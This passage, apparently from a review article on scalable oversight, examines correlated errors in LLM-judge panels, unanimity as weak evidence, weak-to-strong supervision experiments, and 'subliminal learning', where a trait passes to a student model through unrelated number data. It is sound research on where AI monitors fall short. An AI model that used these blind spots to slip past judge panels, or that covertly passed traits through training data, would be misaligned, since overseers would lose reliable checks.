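Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different developers and about 0.436 between judges from the same developer, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different developers. More sophisticated voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

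### Difficulty and contested labels

Kohli adjusted for question difficulty by dividing the questions into three groups according to how much the human labellers disagreed. He then estimated each judge's error rates within each group and simulated independent votes. The table's predictions already include this adjustment. On the main task, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

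Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard a question is for models. As with the capability trend, a baseline built from models' own answers might account for more of the correlation. But questions that are easy for people and hard for every model are still the dangerous ones for someone relying on a panel.

The labels are a bigger concern. At least 80% of people agreed on the answer to only 179 of the 1,000 main questions. On many of the others, a judge that disagrees with the majority may still have a reasonable interpretation. When all nine judges were wrong, just over half of their errors were calling something a contradiction when most people did not. The judges may share a broader idea of what counts as a contradiction, which is a real similarity but not clearly a mistake. Even on the 179 questions where people mostly agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 judges. The RewardBench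 result also suggests that contested labels do not fully explain the shared errors, because its labels do not come from a split vote.

Kohli also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but this is a weak comparison with the models. Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels per question from the pooled human answers, which removed any habits that individual people carry from one question to the next. The human majority also defined the correct answer, so the models could all be wrong together but the people could not.

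### Panels in later studies

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models, each given two different prompts. Their errors on preference judgements had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

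Yet the majority vote of those three was right on 93.3% of 400 RewardBench pairs. The ten small judges had an effective number of 3.75 on the same pairs, but their majority was right on only 60.3%, partly because ties counted as wrong. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict a panel's accuracy. Three very good judges that share most of their errors can still be more accurate than ten mediocre judges that don't.

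Wrong labels could account for some of the leading models' correlation. If 3% of the labels on a two-option test were wrong, judges that were 95% accurate and otherwise independent would have a measured error correlation of about 0.33. For judges with 67% accuracy, it would be only about 0.015. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed their result, but they ran that check on the small models, where label errors matter least.

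Their clearest practical finding is about statistical tests that treat every judge's vote as a separate observation. Ten judges comparing two systems on 100 examples produce 1,000 votes. In one category of questions, treating these as 1,000 separate observations produced a significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that counted each example once found none. In maths, the figure was at most 2%.

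*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful panel. Seven models, with three prompts each, checked 12,726 product listings, for example whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single configuration did better. With three judges, three different models (91.8%) did better than one model with three prompts (89.9%).

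However, the final labels favour the panel. Each listing already had a label from the program that generated it, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened on 89% of listings. The panel was right by definition on those listings, and a single judge that disagreed counted as wrong even if it had found a real error. An expert checked 400 of these listings and found that 3% of the labels were wrong, so the distortion is probably small overall, but it could matter when the panel and its best member score closely. Experts sided with the panel on 786 of the 1,416 listings where it disagreed with the original label.

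### What follows for scalable oversight

Unanimity can be much weaker evidence than it looks. On Kohli's main task, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that if the judges were independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. In the product study, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and found no errors. How far to trust unanimity therefore depends on the task, and the only way to find out is to check some unanimous verdicts. A system that refers only disagreements to people will miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

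Correct answers for even a small sample also let a developer estimate a judge's average error and subtract it from the scores. But according to Kohli's summary of a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model under test. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without the correction would still need at least 500 with it. That reduction is useful, but developers would still depend on experts where experts are scarcest. The limit applies to estimates of a model's overall performance, not to whether a judge is right about a particular answer.

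Reference answers, software tests and proof checkers (programs that verify each step of a formal proof) provide information that adding more judges does not. A program that crashes fails its test no matter how many models approved it. But tests can miss bugs, and a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may overlook the same cases in both.

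Debate and step-by-step supervision might also give a judge new information, but the paper did not test either. A debater could point out an error that the judge would have missed, and a judge who checks each step might find a mistake that doesn't show in the final answer. Neither method helps if every model involved lacks the same piece of knowledge. Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee independent errors either. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated, and the panel went from being equivalent to 2.18 independent judges to 1.94. Those judges worked alone, though, with no opponent looking for flaws in their reasoning.

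## Does a model learn more from a supervisor that errs differently?

A supervisor's mistakes can end up in the model it trains. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this by using a small model to supervise a large one, as a stand-in for a future in which people would have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

A small model, the supervisor, was first trained on correct labels for a task and then labeled fresh examples. A large model, the student, was trained on those imperfect labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model was trained on correct labels. The experiment measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and the comparison copy the student closed. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison copy 80%, the student has closed half of the gap.

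On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

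Burns and colleagues explained the gains as elicitation, meaning that training brings out knowledge the student already has. On this view, the labels mostly show the student which task to do, and the student can do it better than the supervisor. Goel and colleagues propose that the gains also come from complementary knowledge that the student picks up from the supervisor's labels.

### The paper's experiment

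Goel and colleagues used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks with two answer options per question. They ran each of the 12 supervisor-student pairs on every task, which made 180 training runs. For each task, they split about 10,000 training examples into random halves. The supervisor trained on the correct labels for one half, then labelled the other half for the student. The student's training included the same reward for confidence.

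"Great Models Think Alike" measured the student's gain from its own starting accuracy, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the supervisor's accuracy. To get the starting accuracy, the researchers trained a classifier head, a small output layer that turns the student's internal features into a choice between the two options.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student at the start | 75.1% |
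| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Combined ceiling | 89.2% |

The combined ceiling counts a question as correct if either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels gets it right. Goel and colleagues take it as a sign that weak-to-strong training could achieve more than people had thought. But reaching this ceiling would require knowing which model is right every time the two disagree. The ceiling also includes lucky guesses, so two models guessing independently and at random on two-option questions would have a combined ceiling of 75%.

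### Separating the two sources

To separate elicitation from complementary knowledge, Goel and colleagues grouped the test questions by whether the supervisor got them right and whether the student trained on correct labels did. They then checked how often the student trained on the supervisor's labels was correct in each group. The averages above give the approximate size of each group.

| Who gets the question right | Share of questions | Accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels |
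|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97% |
| Only the student trained on correct labels | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12% |

Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, because the supervisor was wrong on those questions, and the 42.2% to complementary knowledge. If so, elicitation matters much more, since, weighted by group size, the second row contributes about 7 percentage points to the student's accuracy and the third about 1. The student may have got some of those questions right before training, so these figures are not gains. The confidence reward may also have biased the result, because it encourages a student to keep its own answer when the supervisor disagrees.

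Chance could explain part of the 42.2%. Goel and colleagues found that training a model on the other half of the data changes about 11% of its predictions, so they attributed most of the 12% in the last row to random flips. But 11% is too low a baseline for the third row. If 11% of all predictions change and accuracy stays at 86.3%, half of the changes, or 5.5% of all questions, must turn a wrong answer into a right one. That is 40% of the 13.7% that the model got wrong.

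A second student trained on correct labels might therefore get many of the third-row questions right without learning from the supervisor. The much lower accuracy in the last row does not rule this out, because questions that both models get wrong are probably harder. Training that second student and testing it on the third-row questions would show how much of the 42.2% came from the supervisor.

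### Does similarity predict the gain?

Before training each student, Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure its similarity to the supervisor on a separate set of questions. The correlation between similarity and the student's later gain was −0.85, so students tended to gain more when the two models were less alike. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but means that similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

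Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. The result therefore shows that students gained more on tasks where the models differed more. It is little evidence on whether a developer with a particular task should choose the more different of two supervisors.

Differences between tasks could produce this pattern without any complementary knowledge. A student that starts out guessing has a CAPA of about 0 with every supervisor, and it also has the most room to improve. Its low similarity may mean only that it has not yet worked out what the task is, which is when elicitation should help most. Controlling for the accuracy gap does not fully remove this problem, because a student at 55% with a supervisor at 60% has the same gap as a student at 90% with a supervisor at 95%, but much more to gain.

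Results for individual supervisor-student pairs give little sign that a student learns more from a supervisor from another model family. The table below shows the trained student's accuracy on questions that only the supervisor got right.

| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B student | Qwen2.5 7B student | Llama 3.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.2% | 34.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.1% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
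| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| Phi-2 | 50.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

All three students did best with Phi-2 as supervisor, which is not from the same family as any of them. Among the other supervisors, the Qwen and Llama students did slightly better with the one from their own family. Each figure covers a different set of questions, so small differences mean little, and one unusual supervisor is not enough evidence that being different helped.

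The choice of supervisors also limits the result. On average, the "weak" supervisor started out more accurate than the student because it had already been trained on the task. Goel and colleagues also dropped three smaller supervisors after finding that they made students worse on some tasks, which removes cases where a supervisor differs from the student mainly by being wrong more often. As with the judges, the result is only a correlation.

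### Disagreement after training

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already linked the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor, but they measured disagreement after training. For tasks where the model predicts a number, they proved that under certain conditions

$$E_{student} \le E_{supervisor} - D$$

Each $E$ is a model's mean squared error against the truth, and $D$ is the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and $D$ is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

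The proof treats the predictions the student could learn to make as a region in space. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex (it has no dents or holes) and contains the truth, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality. Intuitively, the student could have matched the supervisor wherever the supervisor was right, so it fails to copy only the supervisor's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) later derived a related result without requiring convexity.

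Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the pairing with the smallest value of $E_{supervisor} - D$, which requires an estimate of the supervisor's error. Disagreement alone is not enough, because a terrible supervisor also disagrees with the student a lot. The Charikar result is about the student's improvement over the supervisor, not over its own starting point, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that similarity before training predicts the student's gain.

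### Holding the student and task fixed

A more direct test keeps the student and the task the same and changes only the supervisor. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, did this with images. The student was CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and the task was to estimate people's ages from about 20,000 photographs of faces. The supervisors were five image classifiers of different sizes from the ResNet family. The student tended to recover more of the gap when a smaller share of the supervisor's features overlapped with its own. (Features are the patterns that a model uses to make predictions.)

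Dong and colleagues also have a theory of why this happens. Suppose a supervisor learns from a few noisy labels and picks up some of the noise. In their simplified model, the supervisor's error from noise is proportional to $d_w$, the number of independent features it uses. The error that the student inherits is proportional to

$$d_{sw} + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w - d_{sw})$$

where $d_s$ is the number of features the student uses, $d_{sw}$ is the overlap and $N$ is the number of examples the supervisor labels. With 200 supervisor features, 100 student features and 10,000 examples, an overlap of 90 gives 91.1 and an overlap of 10 gives 11.9, compared with 200 for the supervisor itself. Noise in shared features passes straight to the student. Noise in the other features looks random to the student and averages out over many examples.

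This supports the idea that difference helps, but through a different mechanism from the one Goel and colleagues propose. The student gains because it fails to learn the supervisor's errors, and it doesn't need to acquire new knowledge. The theory applies when noise causes most of the supervisor's error and both models can represent the task well. In simulations with little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. The image test covers only five related supervisors, which differed in size as well as overlap.

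Difference could also hurt the student if the supervisor lacks something essential. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), whatever the supervisor cannot represent limits the student, which discards things it could have learned in order to match the supervisor's labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a nonlinear model in which the student avoids this limit by learning the easy features from the supervisor and getting the hard ones from its own earlier training. Which model better describes a real student probably depends on how much the student already knows about the task.

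Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why neither accuracy nor a general measure of difference is enough to choose a supervisor. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can reproduce the supervisors' largest errors. They also prove that a developer generally cannot tell which case applies from unlabelled data alone, however much there is, and so needs some correct labels. Their proofs cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and their experiments use only synthetic data.

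### Finding the labels worth learning from

A developer could keep the same supervisor and try to discard its wrong labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from a supervisor's internal activity, whether each of the supervisor's answers was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct.

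In one test, OLMo2 1B supervised OLMo2 13B. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the supervisor averaged 43.1% and the student started at 73.8%. Training on randomly chosen labels raised the student to only 74.7%, while training on trusted labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. The supervisor was far less accurate than the student and came from the same family, so a good filter can apparently provide much of the benefit that Goel and colleagues hoped to get from diversity.

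The filter needs correct labels too, but they can come from a related set of questions. It became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also only partly solves the problem of the combined ceiling, because a full solution would also require knowing when the student is wrong.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Similarity between models may cause another problem, which accuracy tests would not detect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found that this happened when the two models shared a base model.

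Filtering out wrong answers would not stop this, because nothing is visibly wrong with the numbers. A supervisor with a different origin might stop it. But a high CAPA doesn't show that two models share an origin, since unrelated models can have one too. The later paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters, so the effect may depend on how developers train the student.

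### People as the weak supervisors

People make different mistakes from language models, but this may not make them good supervisors for models that surpass them. Burns and colleagues argue that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. A student could therefore learn to copy a human error that it would never have made by itself. Measuring similarity before training would not detect this danger, which depends on how easily the student can learn the error.

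Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiment may make elicitation look too easy. Their students were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well. No such text would exist for abilities beyond any person's, so those abilities might be harder to elicit. Goel and colleagues' experiment is even less like people overseeing a superhuman model, because its supervisors started out more accurate than their students.

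People who supervise stronger models will probably still need some carefully checked answers, both to find out whether their labels help and to learn which labels to trust. They can get such answers for a proof or a program that they can test. For questions that nobody can check, they would have to rely on what worked on easier ones, and the trust functions' trouble with new formats suggests that it may not work on the harder ones.
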